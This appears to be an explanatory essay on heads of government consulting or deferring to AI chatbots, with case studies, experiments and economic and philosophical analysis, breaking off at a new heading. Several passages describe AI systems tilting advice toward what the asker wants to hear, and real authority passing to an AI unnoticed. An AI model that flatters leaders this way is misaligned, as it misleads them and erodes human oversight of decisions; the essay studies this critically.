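# Wholesale deference to AI strategic advisors and the loss of political judgement

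## How leaders and their staffs use AI advice

An AI strategic advisor is an AI system that recommends courses of action on foreign, security or economic policy to a political leader or the leader's senior staff. Hardly any systems designed for that job appear in the public record. Leaders and officials mostly use general-purpose chatbots (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Elon Musk's Grok) or in-house government tools that run on the same kind of model.

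Some leaders already ask AI chatbots about matters of state. The worry is that this could gradually turn into wholesale deference, which means adopting an advisor's recommendations across a whole class of decisions without forming a judgement that could lead to a different choice. No public evidence yet shows a government doing this on strategy. The evidence on how leaders use AI consists of interviews, leaks and a few released prompts, and much of it comes from people with a reason to make that use look harmless or alarming.

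### How advice normally reaches the top

A head of government sees very little raw information. Ministries such as foreign affairs, defence and finance draft proposals and estimate their cost. Intelligence agencies assess what other governments are doing and may do next. A personal staff of political advisers and private secretaries then decides which papers the leader reads, in what order and with what covering note. The leader often receives a problem as a few pages with two or three options and a recommendation.

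*How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes from inside the British government how far practice can stray from this orderly process. At best, a departmental team and its political advisers spend months researching a policy, testing it against evidence and consulting people who know the field. At other times, a minister arrives with a fixed view, and nobody present has the standing or the incentive to correct it. Gilbert also recalls watching four men from the same school settle a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning. Gilbert's examples of failure include a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in 2014, which the Ministry of Justice rushed through without a pilot and later ended early at a further cost of £467 million. Gilbert favours using AI in policymaking and so has a reason to dwell on human failures, but the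 advice that AI might displace is still often poor.

### Where AI can enter

AI can enter this route at four points. An official can ask a chatbot to summarise a stack of papers, draft a set of options, or recommend one of them. The leader can also skip the officials and ask the chatbot directly.

The first two uses look clerical, and governments have built tools for them. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an undated interim study by AlgorithmWatch, a German and Swiss non-profit, lists several. Britain's Redbox could reformat material as a note for the Cabinet. In summer 2025 it had over 6,000 users, who sent it about 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. Switzerland has GovGPT, which runs on a model from Meta, and Hamburg and Baden-Württemberg have their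 own tools.

A summary involves choices about what to include and what to present as the consensus. If a junior official accepts those choices and passes the paper up, a minister may decide without anyone having weighed the trade-offs behind it. Separate channels of advice are useful only if they can disagree, and AlgorithmWatch warns that officials who prompt similar chatbots in similar ways will tend to get similar answers. To a minister this will look like independent agreement, and no single reader can detect the problem.

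An AI model's recommendations can depend heavily on who is asking and how. AlgorithmWatch ran small tests with the sort of prompts that officials might write. In one, a model had to draft replies to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left German politician and one from the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right chancellor. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model's reply to the first said that strong regulation was better supported, with medium confidence. Its reply to Merz's office favoured caution about regulation, also with medium confidence. The test did not isolate the effect of the sender's identity, because each email also stated its sender's worries and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. A second test changed only the name attached to an argument for nuclear power. The model rated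 the argument's strength at 0.78 when it was attributed to a university economics institute, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation known for opposing nuclear power. Many human readers would do the opposite and give extra weight to a concession from an opponent. These tests show only that such effects can happen, and AlgorithmWatch found other cases in which similar changes made no such difference.

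Errors can also be passed on this way. In a letter to President Donald Trump, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) describe an intelligence report, received by the US military earlier that year, alleging that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military was preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The Democrats are in opposition and were working from press reports. If their account is right, the case shows automation bias, which means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on wrong advice or by missing what the system failed to flag. It also shows that people who handle a report later can catch such an error in time.

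### What leaders say about their own use

The best-known admission came from Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson, who said in an interview published by the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* on 3 August 2025 that he used AI "quite often", though only "for a second opinion". *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes the kind of question he asked: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" The Ukrainian news site dev.ua reports that he used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat. It also reports that technical experts worried about confidential information, that the newspaper *Aftonbladet* accused him of giving in to the oligarchs' AI psychosis, and that his spokesman replied that the prime minister was taking no risks.

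Kristersson described a habit, but not which policies he asked about or whether an answer ever changed his mind. Taken at face value, his questions are good ones, because a leader who asks for the opposite case is looking for disagreement rather than deferring. Tavares (2025), in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, doubts that a consumer chatbot can supply that disagreement, because such systems produce confident prose whether or not it is true and tend to please the person asking. Tavares also objects that European leaders who rely on American products hand part of their policymaking to foreign firms. He runs a company that sells AI policy analysis to governments, so he also has a commercial reason to prefer purpose-built tools, but his objection about pleasing the user matches what AlgorithmWatch saw in its email test.

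Trump has said less about how he uses AI. When reporters aboard Air Force One raised the subject in September 2026, he answered, "I use AI. Yes, I do." When they asked how, he said, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, points out that the remark doesn't show whether he consults chatbots on policy. Trump also posts AI-generated pictures of himself, and may have been referring only to that.

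A few days later *TIME* magazine published a more specific account, which *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces. In December 2025 Musk came to the Oval Office for a private meeting, during which Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said carried drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok answered that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. The next month Trump ordered the capture, and crowds celebrated. Officials said he came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

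This is the closest case on record to a head of government using a chatbot on a question of war, but it supports only limited conclusions. The account rests on one unnamed official. Trump asked for a forecast, and no one has reported that he asked for a recommendation. His policy was already moving in that direction before the conversation, since the boat strikes had begun. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency AFP, notes that there is no evidence the chatbot determined the operation. The episode does show a president asking a commercial product, with its owner in the room, a question that regional specialists are there to answer. His opinion of the product then rose after one correct and not very difficult prediction.

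Better evidence may exist in the records of Trump's chatbot use. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) reports that Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, demanded that the White House keep every prompt Trump had submitted to a chatbot in the course of his duties, along with the answers. They argue that federal law already makes these presidential records. A complete log would let an outsider compare the chatbot's recommendations with what the president then did, which nobody can yet do for any leader.

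Legislators have been more open about their use of AI, and the uses they describe are more ordinary. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama told *The Washington Post* in August 2026 that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida defended her staff after text generated by Claude accidentally appeared in the summary of an amendment to a defence bill. The mistake is notable mainly because everyone who should have read the text missed it. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea went further, publishing a Gemini answer to support his side of a political dispute.

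### What ministries disclose

Official channels reveal surprisingly little about how leaders use AI. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. He gives the system loose ideas, asks it to order them and add two or three more, thinks about the result and repeats the process, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry answered that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as digital minister. Both statements can be true only if none of his chatbot use was part of his work as minister. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its own minister. The chancellery had missed its deadline to respond by the time AlgorithmWatch wrote about the requests, although Chancellor Merz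 had said in a speech that he tried an AI tool on a pensions bill and found its suggestions astonishing, down to the wording.

AlgorithmWatch found no released prompts from Swiss officials either, and GovGPT appears in the Swiss press but not on official government websites. After a request from the magazine *New Scientist*, the British government released seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, including which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. It then rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Seven mild questions from one minister don't show how a whole government uses AI, and AlgorithmWatch says it does not claim that decision-makers are handing over their thinking entirely.

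AlgorithmWatch mentions one suspected large-scale case, the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. The rates puzzled economists and included high figures for very poor countries that buy few American goods. Observers worked out a formula that reproduced the rates and found that several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits, though they warned that it was crude. AlgorithmWatch calls the inference that officials used a chatbot "admittedly unprovable". A hurried official might also have devised such a crude formula unaided.

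### A model built for the president

All of this is improvised use of products made for the general public. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), published by the legal site *Lawfare* in January, Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer studying at Harvard Law School, sketches what a deliberate version might look like. He starts from the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's idea of a "TrumpGPT" that would encode the president's preferences so that any civil servant could check a draft against them. DiNapoli thinks the larger change would be information flowing up from the whole government to one system in the Oval Office. He calls this system the Presidential Model.

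Its design is a hub with spokes. The hub is the interface, the only part the president sees. Each spoke is an AI agent, a model assigned a particular task, with its own streams of classified and unclassified data. The agents could mirror the Cabinet, with one each for State, Defense and Treasury, or divide the work by function, with one for briefings, one for legal analysis and one for red teaming (attacking a plan to find its weaknesses). DiNapoli prefers several agents to one for two reasons. First, if the briefing agent invents a fact about an adversary, separate data stores may keep it from reaching the others. Second, auditors can more easily trace which agent did what.

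The protection described in the first reason helps the agents more than the president. An invented fact kept from the other agents still reaches the hub whenever the president asks for a briefing. How the hub combines the agents' answers determines whether anything there contradicts the invented fact, and DiNapoli leaves that choice to future developers.

DiNapoli's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy debated his options with a group of advisers called the ExComm. He argues that AI could have improved the intelligence they relied on. The CIA had greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba and did not know that nuclear-armed missiles had already arrived. He adds that AI could have given Kennedy one more opinion directly, after the ExComm had given its views.

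DiNapoli calls such a system inevitable because of pressure from two sides. Chief executives increasingly use AI as a "thought partner" to test strategy and look for risks, and a president handles more information than any of them. Below the president, successive administrations have told federal agencies to adopt AI, and the armed forces are building it into their daily work. A president who did not use AI would fall behind both groups. DiNapoli also cites an SAP survey in which 44 percent of senior executives said AI insights would lead them to override a decision they had already planned, and another 38 percent said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. The survey is weak evidence of what executives do, because the question was hypothetical and SAP sells business software.

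The argument gives good reason to expect that presidents will use AI, but much less reason to expect that they will use this design. A president can keep up with chief executives by opening a chatbot on a phone. DiNapoli rules that out because commercial tools leak data and are open to malware, but a president is free to ignore those risks. *TIME* reported that Trump had spent hours with Grok the month before the article appeared.

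DiNapoli assumes that the model would add to the advice a president already receives, and he leaves open what the Constitution would require if a president began to defer to it. Even as an addition, the model could fail because the president trusted it too little or too much. A president who dismissed a correct warning about Soviet troop numbers because a machine had produced it would be showing algorithm aversion, the rejection of automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. An override is any decision, wise or foolish, that departs from the advisor's recommendation. Nobody outside their offices knows how often Kristersson, Trump or Wildberger has overridden a chatbot, or how often any of them has asked one for a recommendation.

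## Consulting, deferring and rubber-stamping

Even a complete log of a leader's chatbot use might not show whether the leader had deferred. A prime minister who judges every piece of advice and one who approves it without reading it could both follow the same good advice a hundred times in a row. They differ in what they would have done if the advice had been bad.

### Four relations to an advisor

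Suppose that after a spying scandal an AI advisor recommends that the prime minister expel a neighbouring country's ambassador. The prime minister can treat this recommendation in four ways.

A political leader consults an AI advisor if she treats its recommendation as one input among several. For example, she also asks her foreign ministry, remembers that a neighbouring country is holding two of her citizens in prison, and then decides. The test is whether she can name something that would have led her to reject the advice.

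She defers if she adopts the recommendation instead of forming her own view. She may read the paper closely and understand it, but she expels the ambassador because the advisor recommended it. The test is whether she would have accepted the opposite recommendation, say a mild note of protest, just as readily.

She delegates if the expulsion goes ahead without further approval from her, because she decided earlier that the advisor's choice would take effect in such cases.

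She rubber-stamps the recommendation if she approves it without examining it, for example by signing the expulsion order as the nineteenth of thirty papers in a folder. She has examined it if something she did between receiving the paper and signing it could have uncovered a mistake.

| Relation | Would she have noticed bad advice? | Could she have chosen otherwise? |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | Often, because she has other information to set against it | Yes |
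| Deferring | Only if the paper was plainly wrong on its face | Legally yes, but she has no alternative in mind |
| Delegating | Not before it took effect | Not in this case, though she could withdraw the grant |
| Rubber-stamping | No | Legally yes, but she gave herself no reason to |

Deferring and rubber-stamping often go together, but either can happen without the other. A leader who has studied an advisor's record and reads every paper may still defer, and may even be right to if the advisor is good enough. A tired leader may rubber-stamp an advisor's recommendations despite distrusting it.

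No leader examines everything, so it makes sense to apply these tests to the leader's office as well as to the leader. If the foreign ministry has examined the expulsion order closely, a prime minister who signs it unread is relying on her ministry, as prime ministers always have. The danger is that both approve the AI's recommendation without examining it. The ministry passes it along expecting the prime minister to check it, and she signs assuming the ministry already has.

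### Why agreement proves little

Suppose an advisor gives good advice in 95 cases out of 100. A careful prime minister who catches four of the five bad recommendations, and never rejects a good one, agrees with the advisor 96 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for one who signs everything. Over twenty decisions, the careful prime minister has a 44 percent chance of never overriding the advisor, so an outsider who sees twenty approvals could hardly tell which kind of prime minister gave them. An occasional override doesn't prove careful judgement either, since a leader might reject a few minor recommendations just to look independent.

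To find out whether people defer to advice, an experimenter has to vary the advice and see whether their choices change with it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this with 50 professional analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). Each analyst worked through a set of data with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

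The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if they had ignored it. Reversing the agent's lean therefore changed the chance that an analyst would pick a given option by 72 percentage points. The agent's lean also had a large effect on whether analysts abandoned a side they had already taken.

A fifth coin flip set the agent's lean on the final recommendation. That lean had a much smaller effect of 17 points, which may have been due to chance, but the earlier decisions had largely settled the outcome by then. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on those decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader describes a similar pattern in business, where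 a recruiter approves the final hire but software has already drawn up the shortlist. A head of government who thinks hard about the last page of a briefing is in the same position if officials let an AI model decide what went into the earlier pages.

The trial does not show that the analysts deferred in the strict sense. An open-minded person choosing between two defensible options may well be persuaded by a good case for either one. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate analysts who were persuaded from those who went along. To separate them, an experimenter would have to make the agent argue a bad case and see which analysts noticed.

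The analysts' answers afterwards give reason to doubt leaders' own accounts of how AI influences them. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. So Kristersson may be sincere when he says that he uses AI only for a second opinion, and still be wrong about its influence on him.

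This evidence applies only partly to politics. The analysts in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) used Claude Code, the company's own product, which the paper presents as a realistic setting for statistical work. They did not answer to voters, no ministry challenged them, and they risked little by following the agent because both options were defensible. But many strategic choices are also between defensible options, and few leaders know as much about the subject they are deciding on as these analysts knew about theirs.

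### Formal and real authority

A leader can keep every legal power and still lose control over decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They observe that a country's president "really controls only a small number" of the executive branch's decisions. Their model is about bosses and subordinates, but it also fits a leader and an AI advisor fairly well.

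The leader and the advisor both look into a set of possible projects. The leader becomes informed with probability E, and the advisor with probability e. An informed leader picks the best project and gains B. If only the advisor is informed, it proposes the project that scores best by its own objectives, which yields the leader on average a share α of B. A share of 1 would mean that the advisor's proposals are as good for the leader as the leader's own best choice. The uninformed leader approves the proposal, because α is above zero and approving it beats doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Inquiry costs the leader time and effort, written g(E), and each further gain in the chance of being informed costs more than the last. The leader's expected payoff is therefore:

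EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Becoming informed is worth B to the leader, but approving the advisor's proposal without investigating would still yield αeB. The marginal value of the leader's own inquiry is therefore B(1 − αe), and a sensible leader investigates until the marginal cost reaches that value.

If an advisor is informed half the time (e = 0.5) and its proposals are worth 80 percent of the best choice (α = 0.8), the leader's own inquiry is worth 0.6B. If e rises to 0.95 and α to 0.9, the inquiry is worth only 0.145B, less than a quarter as much.

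The leader then investigates less, by an amount that depends on the cost of inquiry. The figures below use a simple cost curve on which the marginal cost of inquiry is E times B. This curve is an illustration and does not come from Aghion and Tirole.

| | Weaker advisor | Better advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal value of the leader's own inquiry | 0.6B | 0.145B |
| Leader is informed and decides | 60% | 14.5% |
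| Leader is uninformed and approves the advisor's proposal | 20% | 81% |
| Neither is informed and nothing happens | 20% | 4% |
| Leader's expected gain, after the cost of inquiry | 0.58B | 0.87B |

With the better advisor, real authority passes to the AI in about four decisions out of five. Nobody has changed a law or granted the advisor any power, and the leader has made no mistake. On average, the leader is much better off. The process is hard to resist because each step towards rubber-stamping is reasonable given the quality of the advisor.

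In Aghion and Tirole's model, a leader who delegates gives up the right to overrule the advisor. They also describe an intermediate arrangement, where the advisor can act without prior approval and the leader can reverse the action later at some loss. They compare it to impeachment, by which a legislature can take back authority it has granted to a president. This arrangement works for reversible decisions, such as a tariff, but works badly for a missile strike.

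Some features of the model carry over poorly to AI. Human subordinates work harder when their superiors interfere less, because their proposals are less likely to be overruled, so a boss gains something by staying ignorant. A chatbot doesn't reduce its effort when a leader overrules it, so one of the model's main reasons for leaving subordinates alone disappears. The model also assumes that an uninformed leader would rather approve any serious proposal than do nothing, but in foreign policy doing nothing is often better than a bad plan. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals would do harm, an uninformed principal can withhold approval until the subordinate gives verifiable evidence that the proposal is not harmful. A leader who demands this keeps some real authority, if someone in the office can verify the evidence.

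The model also assumes that the leader can choose E freely each time, so one who investigates little this year can investigate a lot next year just as easily, and that the leader always knows the true values of e and α. Either assumption could be wrong. If the leader thinks α is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, then once the better advisor arrives, the leader will value inquiry at 0.145B when it is worth 0.525B.

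### The president who asked Gemini

The best-documented case of a head of government using a chatbot in a policy dispute comes from South Korea. In October 2026 the country replaced its prosecutors' office with two agencies, one to investigate serious crimes and one to prosecute. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of both to attend Cabinet meetings, contrary to a long convention meant to keep investigators away from politics. According to 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, no prosecutor general had attended a Cabinet meeting in the 25 years since 2000, and police chiefs had attended only three times.

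On 20 October Kim Ji-yong, the first head of the investigation agency, attended the Cabinet. The opposition objected that his agency might have to investigate the president or his ministers. The next day Lee posted on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". The post called the objection "a sophistry" that denied the president's authority over the administration (Son, 2026, *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs*). It cited the constitution and the Government Organization Act, under which the president supervises the heads of central agencies and those heads can attend the Cabinet to discuss their work.

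Opposition politicians then asked Gemini themselves, and *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) collects their results. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations, and received a warning that it could. Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate. Na Kyung-won posted another unfavourable answer and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader asked whether Lee's suspended criminal trials should resume, and reported the reply as "Of course they should resume". Lee Jun-seok of the smaller Reform Party asked why the country did not just replace the president with Gemini.

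That joke assumes that the president had deferred to the chatbot, but the timing suggests otherwise. Lee had been calling for agency heads to attend since January, and Kim had already sat in the Cabinet when the post appeared. An unfavourable answer on 21 October would probably not have made Lee disinvite him. Lee said that he had cited Gemini to show how the criticism defied logic and fact, not because he lacked the answer. A politician has a motive to say this, but the dates support him. Lim (2026), in *Stop saying these things about AI*, a column otherwise severe on the president, also doubts that the decision was reached by asking a chatbot.

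Lee was therefore not deferring, delegating or rubber-stamping. He was not clearly consulting either, because there is no sign that the chatbot's answer informed his decision. He used it to support a case he had already chosen to make. Someone who looks for support still has a view of their own, which a deferring leader lacks. We can't rule out from the published exchange that Lee consulted a chatbot earlier, when he was forming his view.

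His office said in his defence that he "only checked facts on laws with the AI". That describes the statutes he cited but not the word "sophistry", which passes judgement on the people who disagreed with him. The opposition's answers are also a weaker refutation than they appear. Whether the president may invite an investigator to the Cabinet is a legal question, and whether the invitation would damage public trust is a political one, so Gemini could answer yes to both without contradicting itself. *Chosun Ilbo* asked a third question, whether the practice was right, and was told that it was uncommon and that the two agency heads do not in principle attend. This comes closer to contradicting the answer Lee published.

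The episode does show how much the person asking controls the answer by choosing the question. Lee had reason to know that the tool was fallible, because in April he had told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that Gemini's answers sometimes missed the question, as 观察者网 also reports.

A Korean journalist asked the computer scientist Joanna Bryson how outsiders can tell whether a president is in control or simply endorsing a machine's conclusion. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) answered that there is "no simple way to surveil for good use", and that powerful people need a network around them that holds them to account. That network worked in Lee's case, at least in that his opponents could repeat the experiment within hours because he had published the exchange. If he had asked the same question in private, the favourable answer would have gone unchallenged.

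### Advice that accommodates the leader

A leader looking for support will find it especially easily in an AI advisor that tends to tell people what they want to hear. A ruler can discount a courtier's flattery because he knows the courtier wants promotion, but a chatbot has no career to advance, so the leader lacks that reason to discount what it says. Colleagues can also compare what a human aide tells the leader with what the aide tells them, but they usually don't see the leader's private chats with an AI.

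*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models mathematically how AI advice goes wrong. In the model, an AI knows more than the person it advises about some fact that matters to a decision. Its objective weighs both accuracy and how well off the person feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the person would like to believe.

In the model, people who expect the AI's tilt can correct for it, but they still learn less than they would from an honest advisor because the AI's messages also respond less to the facts. People who underestimate the tilt do worse, because they mistake accommodation for information and change their beliefs in response.

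Egorov and Sonin find that distortion by an AI does the most harm when what a leader believes differs from what they want to believe. When the two coincide, there is little reason for the AI to distort its answers. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), an account of the research for general readers, Egorov says that the real problem is people who are "torn between what they think is right and what they prefer to be right". He adds that they are probably also the most likely to turn to AI.

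On this reasoning, Lee's exchange was fairly harmless, because he seems to have both believed and wished that the law was on his side. A president who suspects that an offensive will fail, and badly wants to hear that it will succeed, is in much more danger. The result is theoretical and concerns individuals seeking political advice, so it is still unclear how strongly any real chatbot tilts its advice to a head of government. AlgorithmWatch's email test, in which a model gave two politicians' offices opposite conclusions about AI regulation, at least fits the pattern.

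Another result of the model is that better-informed people receive more informative and less tilted advice. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a leader with a good advisor will investigate less. If both models are right, the leader's growing ignorance would make the advice worse, and a leader who mistook accommodation for agreement on goals would see no reason to start checking again. Neither pair of economists draws this conclusion, and it holds only if the AI tilts its advice.

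Egorov and Sonin also show how an outsider could detect the tilt without knowing the true answer. The outsider asks the AI the same question many times, varying the user's stated goals and stated beliefs separately, and measures how the advice changes. The politicians in Seoul came close to doing this by accident, but different politicians asked different questions, so their conflicting answers cannot show how far Gemini was accommodating any of them.

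## What political judgement is

A leader who defers to an AI advisor stops using her political judgement. Political judgement is the ability to weigh likely effects, values and what people will accept, decide what to do in a particular public situation, and answer for the choice. This definition draws on Aristotle, Isaiah Berlin and Max Weber, who each stressed a different part of it.

### Aristotle, Berlin and Weber

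Aristotle called this ability practical wisdom and distinguished it from theoretical knowledge. Smith (2024), in *Isaiah Berlin and the Aesthetics of Judgment*, describes Aristotle's version as deliberation about particular situations, the kind citizens do on juries and in assemblies. People learn it through practice, as they learn a craft. Aristotle thought it also requires good character, so a minister who skilfully hides a scandal is clever but lacks practical wisdom.

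*Political Judgement* (Berlin, 1957), a talk for BBC radio, attacked the idea that statesmen need a science of society. Suppose a statesman in a crisis asks a team of political scientists to collect similar cases from history and work out the laws behind them. They would find few cases, and what those cases had in common would be too general to help. Berlin thought statesmen need to grasp the particular people, dangers and hopes at work in one place at one time, such as Petrograd in 1917. His main example was Bismarck, who had a feel for how Germans, Frenchmen or Russians would react, like a sculptor's feel for clay. Emperor Joseph II of Austria failed, though he was probably far better read than Bismarck. Unlike Aristotle, Berlin thought that wicked people could have this gift too.

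Smith points out that Berlin never settled whether judgement is a skill people can learn or a talent a few are born with. The answer affects how much an AI advisor could damage judgement, because a skill needs practice and a talent may not. Berlin also gave no test of good judgement apart from success. He remarked that men of good judgement seem luckier than others, but that may be because we credit lucky men with good judgement.

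Berlin's argument against a science of politics applies only partly to AI, because a language model does not have to state general laws. It can read thousands of pages about one crisis in minutes and give an answer specific to it, which is closer to what Berlin admired than to what he attacked. He also wanted something like direct contact with the people involved. A model working from documents has that only at second hand, but so does a head of government who works from briefing papers.

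The sociologist Max Weber was more concerned with character. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he said a politician needs passion, responsibility and a sense of proportion. By passion he meant devotion to a cause, not mere excitement. A sense of proportion is the ability to face facts calmly and keep some distance from people and events. Responsibility separates the leader from the official. A good official carries out an order he thinks wrong as conscientiously as if he agreed with it, while a leader has a personal responsibility that he "cannot and must not reject or transfer". An AI advisor that faithfully follows instructions resembles Weber's good official, and Weber thought good officials made poor political leaders.

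Weber also knew that leaders depend on people who know more than they do. In *Bureaucracy*, he compared a political master facing a trained official to an amateur facing an expert, whether the master was a king, a president or a parliament. When Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. Rulers defended themselves by setting up councils in which one expert could check another. An AI advisor could help a leader in the same way by giving her a second opinion to compare with her ministry's, but it could also become the one expert she cannot contradict. Weber thought an absolute monarch was in some ways weaker than a constitutional king, because the monarch relied on officials alone for information while the king could also learn from public criticism. A president who hears only from a private chatbot likewise has no public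 criticism to learn from.

### A ceasefire offer in five parts

These three accounts suggest dividing a political decision into five parts: forecasting the consequences, ranking values, sensing what people will accept, choosing when to act, and answering for the result. An AI could do some of these better than a leader.

Suppose a president's country has been at war with its neighbour for two years. The neighbour occupies a border province where 200,000 of her citizens live. A mediator proposes a ceasefire along the current front line, which would leave the province's status to later talks.

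**Forecasting the consequences** is one part of political judgement. The president needs to know whether the neighbour would keep the ceasefire or use it to rearm, and how the war would go if she refused. An AI is more likely to do better than her at this than at the other parts, because it can compare dozens of earlier ceasefires and update its estimates every day. It might estimate that fighting on would kill 8,000 more people, and that the chance of losing the province for good is 50 percent if she refuses the offer and 70 percent if she accepts.

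**Ranking values.** Two presidents who believe these numbers can still choose differently. Refusing costs 8,000 lives and improves the chance of recovering the province by 20 percentage points. If nothing else matters, refusing makes sense only for someone who thinks recovering the province is worth more than 40,000 lives (8,000 divided by 0.2). An AI can help by doing this sum and showing the president what her choice implies. It might rank the values more wisely than she does, but no later event will show whose ranking was right. If she asks for a recommendation without saying what she values, the answer will depend on a ranking she didn't choose.

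**Sensing what people will accept.** Parliament has to ratify the ceasefire, the army has to stop firing, and families who fled the province have to put up with it. An AI that reads every poll and millions of posts may judge the national mood better than the country's leader can, but she may know better what a coalition partner's silence meant at last week's meeting, or whether a certain general will obey. What people will accept also depends on who asks them. Voters might accept a compromise from a president who fought in the war but refuse the same terms from her rival.

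**Choosing the moment.** She could accept now, or wait for the neighbour's election in two months and risk losing the offer. An AI can forecast the outcome for each date, but its forecasts may not account for the mediator losing patience unless someone who was in the room reports it. Berlin compared a statesman in a crisis to a driver who comes to a rickety bridge and has no time to survey it. The comparison is weaker now than in 1957, because an AI could assess the bridge in seconds if it had the measurements.

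**Answering for the result.** The president has to defend the ceasefire in parliament and to the families, and she may lose office over it. An AI can draft her speech, but it holds no office to resign or be voted out of. If she deferred to it, voters can still punish her, but the reasons she gives them will be the AI's. Her audience may not notice, since most of the analysts in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial defended their choices with the AI agent's talking points.

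In *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history*, Hörcher (2026) recalls visiting Berlin at Oxford in the late 1980s, as a graduate student from behind the Iron Curtain, and asking what people back home should do. Berlin replied that he could not help at all, and that those affected had to find the answer themselves. Few chatbots would have declined to answer. Berlin's view seems too strict, though, because people can take an outsider's advice and still make the decision themselves.

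The five parts are also hard to separate in practice. The president's values determine which forecasts she asks for. If nobody in her office cares whether children in the province can still go to school in their own language, nobody will ask the AI about it. So even if she hands over only the forecasting, she first has to decide what is worth forecasting.

### Was there much judgement to lose?

Perhaps leaders and their experts never had much judgement. The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost 20 years testing political experts and published the results in 2005. He recruited 284 people from politics, universities, business and journalism (WNYC Studios, *The Guessing Game*). Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election, and the experts divided ten points among them according to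 how likely they thought each one was (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). By 2003 Tetlock had 82,361 forecasts, which he compared with what happened, with forecasts by non-experts and with simple statistical rules (review in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 2007).

The experts forecast less accurately than simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. They were also seriously overconfident, as Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, a Knowledge at Wharton interview. Their accuracy did not depend on years of experience or on whether they were forecasting within their own speciality. But Collins stresses in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that commentators often leave out.

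One trait that did predict accuracy was whether a forecaster was what Berlin called a hedgehog, who knows one big thing and applies it everywhere, or a fox, who knows many things. Tetlock found that foxes forecast better, which fits Berlin's warning about leaders who force events into a theory.

Tetlock's results count against Berlin more than against Weber. Berlin credited Bismarck with a gift for guessing how things would turn out, and most of Tetlock's experts showed little sign of it. Berlin could reply that he was describing a few exceptional statesmen, but then most governments would have little of this gift to lose. Weber's demands are mostly about commitment and responsibility, which the study didn't test. It also didn't test heads of government making their own decisions.

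People also seem able to get better at forecasting. Tetlock says that a later project, paid for by the American intelligence agencies, showed that it is possible to spot and cultivate forecasting talent. So even if most leaders now forecast badly, an office that hands all its forecasting to an AI could lose the chance to improve.

### How well AI forecasts

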